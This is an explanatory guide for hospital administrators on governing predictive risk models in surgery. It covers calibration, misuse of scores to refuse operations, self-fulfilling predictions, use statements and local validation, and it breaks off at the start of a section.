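# How hospital administrators can prevent the misuse of AI predictions in surgical decisions

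## Predictive AI in surgical care and the ways it is misused

Predictive AI in surgery is software that makes predictions from a patient's records or a hospital's own data. It may estimate the chance of a wound infection, a death within 30 days of the operation or an unplanned return to hospital. It may also estimate how many nights a patient will stay or how many minutes an operation will take. Some of this software uses recent machine-learning methods, and some uses statistical formulas that hospitals have had for decades. The term "predictive model" covers both, because both produce a number that somebody then acts on.

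A predictive score can be wrong for a particular patient. A clinic can also use an accurate score for a purpose it can't support, such as declining to operate because a patient's score is high. Much of the responsibility for preventing such misuse falls to people who never meet the patient but who buy the software, decide who sees its output and write the rules about what happens next.

### How a complication score works

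A predictive model might, for example, estimate the chance of a major complication within 30 days of surgery. It uses facts the hospital has on file before the operation, such as the patient's age, planned procedure, existing diseases, medicines and recent blood results. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, so that its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible.

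In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, each input multiplies the patient's odds by a fixed amount. Suppose a healthy patient having a minor procedure has a 4% chance of a major complication, which is odds of 1 to 24. If kidney disease doubles the odds and a bowel resection triples them, a patient with both has odds of 6 to 24, or 6 chances in 30, which gives a risk score of 20%. (The multipliers are invented, and a real model usually has many more.) Random forests and neural networks let the inputs combine in ways that a list of multipliers can't show, but they do not always predict better. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of six techniques in which logistic regression slightly outperformed random forests.

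A complication score of 20% means that about 20 of 100 patients with records like this patient's should have a major complication, but it does not show which 20. Everyone in the developers' data had an operation, so the score describes only what happens with surgery. Estimating what would happen to the same patient without surgery requires a separate prediction.

A fictional hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, each on a different patient. Major complications follow 1,000 of them, so the average risk is 10%. The hospital has bought a model that predicts this risk and has set a threshold of 20%. Any patient who scores above the threshold is flagged for an action, such as a review by a senior anaesthetist. The model flags 1,500 patients a year, or about six on each of 250 operating days. At least 500 of them will have no major complication, because only 1,000 patients a year have one.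 If the scores are accurate on average, more than 300 of the flagged patients will have a major complication.

Two measures, discrimination and calibration, describe how good such scores are. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a patient who has the event scored higher than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The fictional hospital has 1,000 patients with a complication and 9,000 without, which makes 9 million possible pairs of one patient from each group. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the scores rank 7.2 million of those pairs correctly. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event.

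A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave every patient in this hospital a score of 10%, the predicted and observed totals would match exactly, but the AUROC would be 0.5, which is useless for choosing whom to review. If a fault doubled every score in a model whose scores were all below 50%, the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, would not change, but patients with a true risk of 11% would cross the 20% threshold and the number of flags would jump. An administrator who sees only an AUROC in a vendor's brochure therefore cannot tell how many patients the threshold will flag. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers studying surgical models also stop at measures of discrimination and do not show how the predictions affected clinicians' behaviour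 or patients' outcomes.

### Where predictions meet surgical care

Surgeons and patients may first use AI predictions when deciding whether to operate and which operation to perform. They may weigh the estimated risk of complications against the expected benefit, or choose a smaller procedure. Once they have decided on surgery, clinicians can use the same risk score to prepare the patient, for example by treating anaemia, changing medicines or asking a cardiologist for an opinion.

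During an operation, predictions mostly concern the next few minutes, and the team has little time to question them. Alghoul and colleagues found fewer applications during surgery than before it, and they name data availability, real-time operation and fit with the team's workflow as the obstacles. After the operation, staff decide whether the patient goes to an ordinary ward or intensive care, how often nurses take observations, when to call a doctor and when to send the patient home.

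Managers use other predictions outside consultations. They can add up expected stays to estimate how many intensive care beds next week's patients will need, use forecasts of operating time to fill a theatre's day, or use risk estimates to help decide the order of a waiting list. Each use affects patients who may not know that a model influenced their date of surgery.

A score that suits one of these points may not suit the next. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after major abdominal surgery, notes that preoperative preparation and postoperative surveillance need different predictors, timing, thresholds and actions. A complication score calculated the week before surgery does not account for heavy bleeding in theatre or a fever on the second night. A ward team that still relies on it on the third day is monitoring the patient with an outdated score meant for preoperative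 preparation.

It is not well established how much these uses improve care. Alghoul and colleagues included 55 sources, of which only 8 were primary research and the rest were reviews. They judged the evidence for preoperative uses the most mature, but found few prospective tests in any phase of care.

### Over-reliance, misapplication and under-reliance

**Over-reliance** means following a prediction when the clinician's other evidence should have led to a different judgement. Ben Hmido and colleagues give an example from bowel surgery, using a model that predicts anastomotic leaks, in which the join between two ends of bowel fails and the contents escape into the abdomen. The prediction may weigh against a surgical approach based on general trends, while the surgeon knows about the patient's earlier operations and can see the state of the tissue. A surgeon who changes the plan because of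 the score, despite this evidence, has over-relied on it.

Behind many such cases lies automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. The overlooked problem is easy to forget. In the fictional hospital 8,500 patients a year carry no flag, and some of them will have major complications; a doctor who takes the missing flag as reassurance may be slow to examine a patient whose pulse is climbing. (How often clinicians really behave this way is a matter for experiments.)

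**Misapplication** is using a prediction, even an accurate one, for a decision, patient group or moment it was not built or tested for. Ben Hmido and colleagues describe how an insurer could use a leak model, meant to help surgeons, to raise premiums or deny cover. They also cite the American Medical Association's warning that health insurers increasingly automate refusals of prior authorization, often without a clinician's oversight.

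Hospitals can do something similar without an insurer. Suppose the fictional hospital made its 20% threshold a limit for elective surgery. It would then deny the operation to a patient with bowel cancer and an accurate score of 25%, although nobody had estimated the risk of leaving the cancer in place. Alghoul and colleagues warn that opaque or poorly calibrated models can lead to inappropriate avoidance of surgery, but here the model is well calibrated and the rule causes the harm.

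**Under-reliance** is ignoring a prediction that would have improved the judgement. Imagine a patient in the same hospital who looks fit but has a score of 35%, mostly because of kidney results that the surgeon has not opened. The surgeon dismisses the flag as another false alarm and books an ordinary ward bed, where the patient has observations every six hours and deteriorates overnight. This is under-reliance because the score reflected information that the surgeon lacked and could have checked in a minute. The bad outcome alone does not prove it, since a surgeon may have sound reasons to set a score aside and still be unlucky.

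These terms are worth keeping apart because each problem has a different remedy. A hospital can reduce over-reliance by asking for the clinician's own assessment before the score appears, showing which facts the model leaves out, and allowing time to check the score. These steps don't prevent misapplication, because a clinician could check the cancer patient's 25% carefully and find it correct, and the rule would still cancel the operation. Preventing misapplication requires a written limit on what the score may decide and controls on who receives it. To reduce under-reliance, a hospital can give clinicians reasons to pay attention, such as evidence that the scores are accurate for its own patients, fewer unnecessary flags, and a useful action attached to each flag.

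A remedy for one misuse can also make another worse. If an administrator blames all three cases on too much faith in computers and sends out a stern warning about AI, the surgery limit would stay in force, and the surgeon with the fit-looking patient would probably be even quicker to dismiss the flag.

### How many hospitals use predictive models, and how many check them

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of US hospital chief executives, whose 2025 version is the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025). The federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC, analysed the 2023 and 2024 rounds in its data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). In 2024, 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023.

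The office also looked at whether hospitals that use such models had evaluated them on data from their own hospital or health system:

| Local check | 2023, all or most models | 2024, all or most models | 2024, at least a few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | 58% | 79% |

Bias here means a model performs worse for some groups of patients than for others, for example by raising more false alarms for one group.

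An earlier, widely reported study in *Health Affairs* gave lower figures, with 61% of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill's (2025) summary for the University of Minnesota, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Most of the difference from 82% and 74% comes from how hospitals were counted. The *Health Affairs* figures use 2023 data and are close to the federal shares for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, whereas 82% and 74% include hospitals that had checked only a few. With those hospitals included, 80% already checked accuracy in 2023. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, an independent analysis of the same surveys by Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), supports this reading. It also shows real improvement on the stricter count, with accuracy checks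 rising about 8 points, from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and bias checks about 12 points, from 45% to 56.9%.

The strict count is more useful to an administrator because the 82% can include hospitals that have tested their sepsis model but not their surgical model. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) widens the 2024 group to include hospitals whose models run outside the health record. In this wider group, 46.7% of hospitals carried out all three kinds of check on most or all of their models, and 32.6% carried out none of the three on that many models.

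Even the strict figures deserve some caution. They are self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and only about half the hospitals responded. The questionnaire covers predictive models in general, with no separate count for surgery, and respondents reported whether an evaluation took place, not what it found. Some did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%).

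Checking also varies by type of hospital. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. In *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), the American Hospital Association presented this gap to executives as a threat to equity in care. Among hospitals that used models, ASTP/ONC found that 41% of independent hospitals had evaluated accuracy for all or most of them, compared with 76% of those in systems.

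In the newest survey, from 2025, 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI of some kind and 57% had it integrated with the health record (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 57% is not directly comparable with the earlier 71%, because the 2024 question included apps that staff open from the record, while the 2025 survey asked separately about integrated and non-integrated tools. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as non-use, whereas the federal brief excluded those answers. This second change explains little of the gap, since the 2024 figures from Everson and colleagues, which keep nearly all respondents in the total, still put 68.5% of hospitals in the integrated group. The new wording or a real decline must account for most of the gap, and the surveys do not separate the two. Richwine and colleagues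 do not report on evaluation, so the 2024 figures are the ones to use for that. None of these figures should be applied to hospitals in other countries, where record systems and rules for buying software differ.

### What administrators control

Administrators decide whether to acquire a model, though this decision is easy to miss. According to ASTP/ONC, 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 used models from their health record vendor, so a new model may arrive as a setting in software the hospital already owns, without a tender or committee review. Switching it on is still a decision to acquire it. Administrators also control who sees a score, whether the surgeon alone or also the scheduling office and billing department, and how it is displayed, including whether its limits appear beside it. The American Hospital Association now asks hospitals to report the share of their tools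 for which they have information on development, testing, intended use and out-of-scope use, and the share for which end users can see that information. Hospitals could reasonably ask themselves the same questions before they are surveyed.

Whether a flag leads to action depends on staffing. If each review in the fictional hospital takes 20 minutes, 1,500 flags need 500 hours of an anaesthetist's time a year. Without those hours, people learn to close the alerts. The administrator's remaining tasks are to set rules for what a score may and may not trigger, and to decide who checks whether practice follows them. The surveys suggest that responsibility for oversight is unclear as often as it is missing. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP/ONC that more than one body was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several bodies can check each other's work, but each may also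 assume that another has done it.

The decision about a particular operation stays with the surgeon and the patient. Ben Hmido and colleagues argue that accountability must remain with the surgeon, who can weigh the score against clinical and ethical considerations that it leaves out. The legal duties of the surgeon and hospital are a separate question. Patients also have priorities and circumstances that hospital records don't fully cover. Two people with the same 20% risk and the same painful hip can reasonably make different choices. One may choose surgery because she wants to walk to the shops again, while the other declines because he is caring for his wife and cannot risk a month in hospital.

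## Deciding which decisions a prediction may inform

### Listing the models in use

Before a hospital can limit which decisions a score may inform, it has to find out which scores its staff use. Purchasing records are a poor guide because many models come as settings in software the hospital already owns. The records also omit the calculators that surgeons open in a web browser and the formulas that departments keep in spreadsheets.

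It helps to look for predictions both in the hospital's software and among its staff. The IT department can ask each vendor to list every predictive feature in its product, with its version and whether it is switched on, and then trace where each number goes, such as a patient's chart, a work list or a nightly report to the scheduling office. A colleague can ask staff in the preoperative clinic, the wards, theatre scheduling and the billing department which numbers they look at when making decisions. The two lists will differ. If nobody on the wards mentions a model that IT has found, it may be producing predictions that nobody reads. If staff rely on a number that IT can't trace, it probably comes from a website.

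Suppose the fictional hospital's search finds seven models: the complication score, a sepsis alert, a readmission score, a length-of-stay estimate, a forecast of operating time, a web calculator for death after surgery, and a spreadsheet in which one bowel surgeon estimates leaks. The next step is to list every decision that each model informs, as there is often more than one. *Emergency laparotomy preoperative risk assessment tool performance*, a review of risk tools for urgent abdominal operations, notes that such predictions can inform discussions with families, decisions on whether to operate, and the allocation of theatre time or critical care beds. National audits in the UK and in Australia and New Zealand recommend these tools as best practice. A hospital that follows the recommendation gets a prediction with at least three uses, and evidence that supports one use does not support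 the others.

### Writing a use statement

A use statement is the hospital's written record of which decisions a prediction may inform and for which patients. The hospital usually has to write it, because papers that present new models seldom specify how the predictions should support treatment decisions, and reporting guidelines do not require them to, according to *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in surgical consent, recommends that, at a minimum, clinicians use a model only for a defined purpose, population, outcome and time horizon. The administrator also needs to specify when the prediction is made, which decisions it must not inform, what clinicians should do when it reaches a set threshold, and who is answerable for its use.

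For the fictional hospital's complication score, the statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | A major complication, assuming that the operation goes ahead with the hospital's usual care |
| Time span | 30 days from the operation |
| Moment of prediction | At the preoperative clinic, once blood results are in and at least three weeks before the operation; staff recalculate it if the planned procedure changes; it expires when the operation starts |
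| Patients covered | Adults booked for planned surgery, which is all the surgery this hospital does |
| Decisions allowed | Whether a senior anaesthetist reviews the patient; which extra preparation to offer; how to describe the risks of surgery to the patient |
| Decisions forbidden | Refusing or cancelling an operation because of the score; postponing one, unless the patient agrees and preparation fills the time; setting a place on the waiting list; giving less care to patients without a flag; any use by insurers or billing staff |
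| Action at the threshold | Above 20%, a senior anaesthetist reviews the patient for 20 minutes within five working days and records what changed as a result |
| Named owner | The clinical lead for preoperative assessment, entered by name, with a named deputy |

The first row states an assumption that vendors often leave out. Van Geloven and colleagues want every model to come with a description of how its predictions account for treatment. A reader who sees "assuming that the operation goes ahead" is less likely to mistake the score for a judgment about whether to operate.

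The expiry time keeps the ward team from using a preoperative prediction on the third night after surgery. The three weeks of notice allow time to treat anaemia. If the patient were flagged the day before the operation, the anaesthetist could do little except cancel it.

The ban on refusing surgery because of the score forbids cancellations based on the score alone. The risk of surgery is still a proper part of the decision. A patient may decline an operation after the surgeon explains that about 25 in 100 people with similar records have a major complication. The team may also cancel if the anaesthetist's review finds untreated heart failure. Administrators can apply the rule by requiring a written reason for every cancellation after a flag and checking that the reason still makes sense with the score crossed out.

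Hospitals also need to keep predictions away from people who could use them for forbidden decisions. If the scheduling office receives the complication score in its nightly report, compliance depends on everyone there having read the statement and remembering it in a busy week. Removing the score from the report is more reliable. Similarly, leaving the leak score out of the billing data sent to insurers prevents them from using it to raise premiums.

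### Why surgical risk does not settle whether to operate

Suppose patient A has a 12% risk of dying within a year with surgery and a 40% risk without it, while patient B has a 3% risk with surgery and a 2% risk without it. A hospital that refuses patients whose risk with surgery is above 10% will turn away patient A and accept patient B.

Judged by survival alone, the rule favors the wrong patient. Among 100 patients like A, 12 die if surgeons operate and 40 die if they don't, so the rule leads to 28 more deaths. Among 100 patients like B, surgery adds one death. Patient B may still have a good reason to want surgery, such as hip pain that keeps him awake at night, and he may accept an extra 1-in-100 chance of dying to be rid of it. But his low surgical risk isn't itself a reason to operate, and A still has good reason to have surgery despite her high risk.

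A surgical risk score estimates a patient's risk with surgery but not the risk without it. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) points out that an algorithm can identify patients with severe heart failure, and so show that somebody has to make a decision, without providing any information on whether a transplant is their best option.

Cardiac surgeons have used EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, for more than two decades. Van Geloven and colleagues report that it has been suggested as a way to decide whether to operate, although everyone in its development data had surgery. They found the same mismatch in research on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies in a systematic review of prognostic models for ECMO used only patients who had received the treatment,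 yet 11 of them stated that their main aim was to support the decision to start it.

The two risks must also cover the same period. Suppose that 10 of the 12 deaths with surgery among patients like A occur in the first month, compared with 3 of the 40 deaths without it. Surgery then looks more than three times as dangerous as leaving the disease untreated over 30 days, even though it saves 28 lives over a year. Many surgical scores cover only 30 days, which is sensible for judging an operation's safety but misleading for deciding whether to have it.

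A low risk score can also mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that estimated the risk of death for patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. The model gave low risks to patients with asthma because such patients had often received intensive hospital care in the past and had done well with it. Sending them home would have removed the care that made their risk low.

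The same could happen in the fictional hospital. If its anaesthetists have always watched patients with severe sleep apnoea closely overnight, those patients will have had few complications and will tend to score below 20%. If a manager then stops the overnight watch because these patients have no flag, their low scores will be wrong. The use statement therefore forbids giving less care to patients without a flag.

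### What evidence of benefit would look like

To let software inform the decision to operate, a hospital would need two estimates of each patient's outcome, one with surgery and one without. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "predictions under interventions". They are much harder to produce than an ordinary risk score, because no patient's record contains both outcomes.

The death rate among patients who did not have surgery is a poor estimate of a fitter patient's risk without it. Suppose 60% of the hospital's unoperated bowel cancer patients died within a year. Many of them went without surgery because they were too frail for it, so telling a fit 60-year-old that she has a 60% risk of dying within a year without an operation would exaggerate her risk and frighten her. Statisticians call it confounding when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

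Confounding can even reverse a treatment's apparent effect. A New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, built from the records of more than 400,000 people, includes blood pressure medicine among its inputs. In an example from van Geloven and colleagues, a woman who smokes and takes the medicine has an estimated five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medicine entry to "no", the estimate drops to 8%. This does not mean she should stop taking the medicine, because people on it had probably had high blood pressure in the past, which raised their risk and which the model did not include.

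Researchers can correct for such differences if they have recorded them. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to get surgery, and they also die sooner, so a fair comparison has to take age into account. A genetic variant that affects survival doesn't distort the comparison in this way if the doctors didn't know about it when they chose the treatment. In a real hospital, many things sway a surgeon, and some of them, such as how the patient walked into the room, may never be recorded. An analyst can test how far an unrecorded factor of a given strength would shift the result, but can't prove that no such factor exists.

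Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. If a trial has compared surgery with the alternative in patients like the hospital's, its result is the natural starting point. But that result is an average, and most trials are too small to show how the benefit varies across combinations of age, frailty and tumour type. Their strict entry criteria also tend to exclude some of the patients a hospital most needs to know about.

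Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that a finished trial can still be used to test a proposed rule. Suppose a trial assigned patients to surgery or no surgery by coin toss, and the proposed rule is to operate only on patients with a score below 30%. By chance, about half the patients will have received the treatment the rule calls for: those below 30% who were assigned to surgery and those at or above 30% who were not. Their average outcome estimates how patients would fare under the rule. If the average outcome for everyone assigned to surgery is better, operating on everyone beats the rule. The estimate assumes that clinicians would always follow the rule, but in practice they won't.

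The most direct evidence comes from a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. The trial measures the effect of introducing the model, including how clinicians use it in practice. It is slow and expensive, and it doesn't check whether the estimates for individual patients are right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that where such a trial is cheap, a hospital may reasonably build an ordinary risk model and test it that way. An ordinary model may improve decisions, but its accuracy can't show in advance that it will.

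A score should face a higher bar than a surgeon's judgment, even though surgeons already turn patients down without a trial behind each refusal. A surgeon's refusal rests, at least in principle, on a comparison with the alternatives, which the score does not contain. Surgeons also make mistakes in different directions, and a patient can ask for a second opinion, whereas a threshold repeats the same mistake for every patient above it, in every clinic that uses it. Until a vendor can produce evidence about treatment benefit, "whether to operate" belongs in the forbidden row. Administrators can ask the vendor what would happen to the same patient without the operation, and how the vendor knows.

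### Self-fulfilling predictions

A harmful rule often does not show up in the model's performance figures. Suppose a model predicts 40% mortality over a year for a group of 100 patients. If surgeons operated on all of them, 25 would die, compared with 45 without surgery. The hospital regards 40% as too dangerous and refuses the operations, so 45 patients die instead of 25.

Refusing the operations added 20 deaths and also hid the model's error. The model predicted 40 deaths in a group of 100 and 45 occurred, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the model looks almost right to an analyst who compares the two. If the surgeons had operated, 25 patients would have died. That is too far below 40 to blame on chance, and somebody would probably have asked what was wrong with the model.

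Even an accurate model can harm patients when it is used to decide who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped and gives it to those it helps least. The patients with fast-growing tumours die even sooner, and the model's prediction still proves correct.

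The example is hypothetical, but doctors do sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite small cell lung cancer, for which doctors have prognostic scores intended to prevent overtreatment of patients they expect to do badly anyway.

Discrimination can improve while patients come to harm. Suppose that, besides the 100 high-risk patients, there are 100 low-risk patients, of whom 5 die after surgery. When surgeons operate on everybody, 25 high-risk patients also die, and a score that only separates the two groups has an AUROC of about 0.70 (counting ties as half). After the hospital stops operating on the high-risk group, deaths in that group rise to 45 while low-risk deaths stay at 5. The AUROC rises to about 0.77, which would look like progress in a quarterly report.

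The reverse can happen when a score brings extra care. If the hospital operates on everyone but prepares the high-risk group so well that deaths there fall from 25 to 15, the AUROC drops to about 0.64, because some of the patients the model ranked highest now survive. An administrator who withdrew the model because of this drop would be ending a programme that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting: one yes-or-no fact about each patient, a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, and a new rule that treats according to a threshold. If the treatment benefits both groups and the rule reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the rule also does harm, because it takes a helpful treatment away from one group. The proof holds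 whatever the original AUROC was, so excellent results in the vendor's tests don't rule out this harm.

They also found that, in the same setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. If a vendor boasts that a model's predictions matched outcomes perfectly both before and after launch, the model may have had no effect on those outcomes.

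These are mathematical results, backed by simulations in which the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. They show that the danger doesn't require unusual conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals, where patients differ in many ways and surgeons don't follow a threshold mechanically. The case against a refusal rule is still strong, because a hospital that operates on everyone who might benefit and then starts refusing patients with high scores is close to the situation in the proof.

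Surgical record-keeping makes the problem harder to spot. A registry of operations includes only patients who had surgery, so the 45 people who died after a refusal may not appear in it. The hospital would see fewer high-risk cases and a lower death rate in theatre, and might regard both as improvements. If it does count the refused patients and later refits the model to its own records, their deaths will seem to confirm that such patients do badly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, warns that such feedback loops can entrench existing bias against marginalised groups.

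To remedy this, a hospital can start by listing every patient whose operation it refused or cancelled after a flag, along with the reason and the patient's condition at the end of the period the score covers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should watch for changes in treatment and patient outcomes ahead of changes in accuracy. The first change to look for is a fall in the number of high-risk patients having surgery, which a hospital can see within weeks, long before it can count deaths over a year.

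### Stand-in outcomes and late data

Some predictions are unsuitable for a decision because the developers predicted something other than what the hospital wants to know. The best-known case comes from general medicine. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted future costs. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Choosing patients by predicted cost was therefore unfair even if the predictions were accurate.

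Surgical data contain many similar stand-ins. Length of stay is a poor measure of how ill a patient is, because some people stay an extra week when nobody at home can look after them. Readmission to the same hospital misses patients who go to a different emergency department and counts those who die at home as successes. A complication code in the billing record shows what a coder wrote down, which depends partly on what the hospital is paid for. When filling in the "outcome predicted" row, an administrator should therefore ask which database field the developers used and record that if it differs from the name on the screen. For example, a "readmission score" might be recorded as "return to this hospital, for any reason, within 30 days".

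A model may also perform well in tests because its developers gave it facts that nobody has when the decision is made. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* cites models, tested on 111,888 operations, that used data from before and during surgery and were good at distinguishing patients who had certain complications from those who didn't. These models might help a team choose the level of care after surgery, but they can't inform a consent discussion the week before, when there is no blood loss or operating time to enter. Diagnosis codes can cause the same problem less obviously, because a hospital may assign them after discharge but date them to the day of admission, which makes them look in old records as if they had been available from the start.

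Before buying a model, administrators can list its inputs and note when each one appears in the live record. If the fictional hospital scores patients three weeks before surgery and one input is a blood test from the morning of the operation, the software must leave that value blank or fill in a guess, and the vendor's published accuracy no longer describes how the model will perform in the clinic. The hospital can ask for a version without that input, or run the prediction later and not use it for decisions made before then.

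### Tying a score to extra preparation

*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a review by Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), summarises a Danish study that shows a safer way to use a score. The researchers built a model from registry data on 18,403 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery, tested it on another 806, and then used it in the care of 194. The model sorted patients into four groups by their predicted risk of death within a year. Each group had its own package of care before, during and after the operation, with more intensive care for patients at higher risk.

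Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of the patients treated this way, compared with 28.0% of a group who had received standard care, a difference of about 17 people among 194 patients. Medical complications were also less common (23.7% compared with 37.3%), and there were fewer readmissions.

The model in this study predicts the risk of death within a year, while the packages aim largely to prevent complications in the weeks around surgery. Using the first risk as a stand-in for the second seems reasonable here, because frailty and illness contribute to both, and the researchers measured complications directly rather than assuming they would fall. Errors also do less harm than they would under a rule that refuses surgery to high-risk patients. A patient whom the model wrongly places in a high-risk group gets physical training and dietary advice she didn't need, but she still gets her operation.

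It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the hospital between the two periods, such as the staff or the mix of patients, could have contributed. Such changes can have large effects. *Emergency laparotomy preoperative risk assessment tool performance* reports that 30-day mortality after emergency laparotomy in the UK fell from 12.7% to 9.2% over eight years of a national audit, during which hospitals introduced risk assessment as one part of a large bundle of care. That decline does not show how much the risk scores contributed. The Danish patients also received a score and a package of care together, and Nikitaras and colleagues note that the study could not separate the two. The same packages might have worked as well if an experienced surgeon had assigned them.

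Public accounts of the study are less careful. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025), credits the AI tool with reducing complications by 32–36% and mentions a test on 1,000 patients. That total matches the 806 patients in the validation group plus the 194 whose care the model guided. An administrator who cites the reduction at a board meeting should give the number of patients as 194, not 1,000.

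*Beyond static risk scores*, a study of a newer prediction method, counts 103 machine-learning systems for the period around surgery and finds that only one, for colorectal surgery, was associated with better outcomes after it was introduced.

The Danish group is now running a randomised trial that should help to separate the effect of the score from that of the packages. *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, Zealand University Hospital's registration for the study, lists a planned enrolment of 1,200 patients at seven hospitals. Randomisation determines whether a surgeon assesses a patient's risk alone or with the model's help. Both groups use the same four packages, so a difference between the groups should come from how the hospital assessed risk.

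The investigators expect that difference to be small. They chose the size of the trial to detect a saving of about $95 per patient, whereas the University of Copenhagen put the saving in the earlier study at about 18,000 Danish kroner (well over $2,000). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one comes from comparing the whole pathway with standard care, and they may not include the same costs. Still, the gap suggests that the investigators attribute most of the saving to the packages. A hospital that bought the software without paying for the physiotherapists and dieticians would get only the part with the smaller expected effect.

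The registration is also a useful model for the forbidden row of a use statement. The score is not used to decide whether a patient is eligible for curative surgery or to make decisions about chemotherapy and radiotherapy. A team of specialists decides eligibility before the patient enters the trial. Only experienced colorectal surgeons, who can reach a decision without the algorithm, have access to it.

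However, patients in the two highest risk groups may wait two to four weeks longer for their operation while they train, eat better and have their anaemia treated. Zealand University Hospital cites a systematic review and Danish data awaiting publication to argue that delays of up to seven weeks do not shorten long-term survival in stage I to III colorectal cancer. That evidence does not cover other operations, and it offers little reassurance about a delay without any preparation. In the fictional hospital, a flagged patient who agrees to wait three weeks should leave the clinic with the first training session and iron infusion booked. If the hospital can't provide them, the operation should go ahead on its original date.

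## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients, before launch and during use

A use statement limits the decisions a score may be used for, but the score must also be accurate for the hospital's own patients. Published results seldom show whether it is. Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, reviewed 103 studies of machine-learning models for surgical patients. Only 13% of the studies included a test on an independent dataset, and the reviewers rated 90% at high or unclear risk of bias.

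A hospital can do its own testing in four stages, first on past records, then on current patients with the output hidden from clinicians (silent running), then in a single clinic, and finally across the hospital with continued monitoring. Before each stage, it should write down which result would stop the process, because a project team that has spent six months on installation can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing figure.

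### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), developed in the UK, estimates the risk of death within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery from six facts known before the operation. Researchers in New Zealand applied it to 360,140 patients who had surgery in 2013 and 2014. The tool ranked patients by risk very well (AUROC 0.906), but its probabilities were too inaccurate to use. Its calibration slope, which should be close to 1, was 5.32. The researchers then built a national version that also included sex and ethnicity, and its slope for deaths within a month was 1.12.

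The same tool did better in Sweden. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.91 and good calibration in 17,965 patients at four hospitals. *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* reports a third test, on 22,631 patients in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, in which the AUROC was 0.90 but the predicted risks were too high. The three AUROCs are almost identical, so they don't show where a surgeon could safely quote the predicted risks to a patient.

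*Australasian ACPGBI risk prediction model for 30‐day mortality after colorectal cancer surgery* describes a test of a British model on 6,727 patients from six Australian hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.88, but it predicted about six times as many deaths as occurred. A patient with a real risk of 1% might have been told it was near 6% and declined an operation she needed. The British model performed well after the researchers recalibrated it by adjusting its probabilities to match local results.

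### What a test at another hospital can establish

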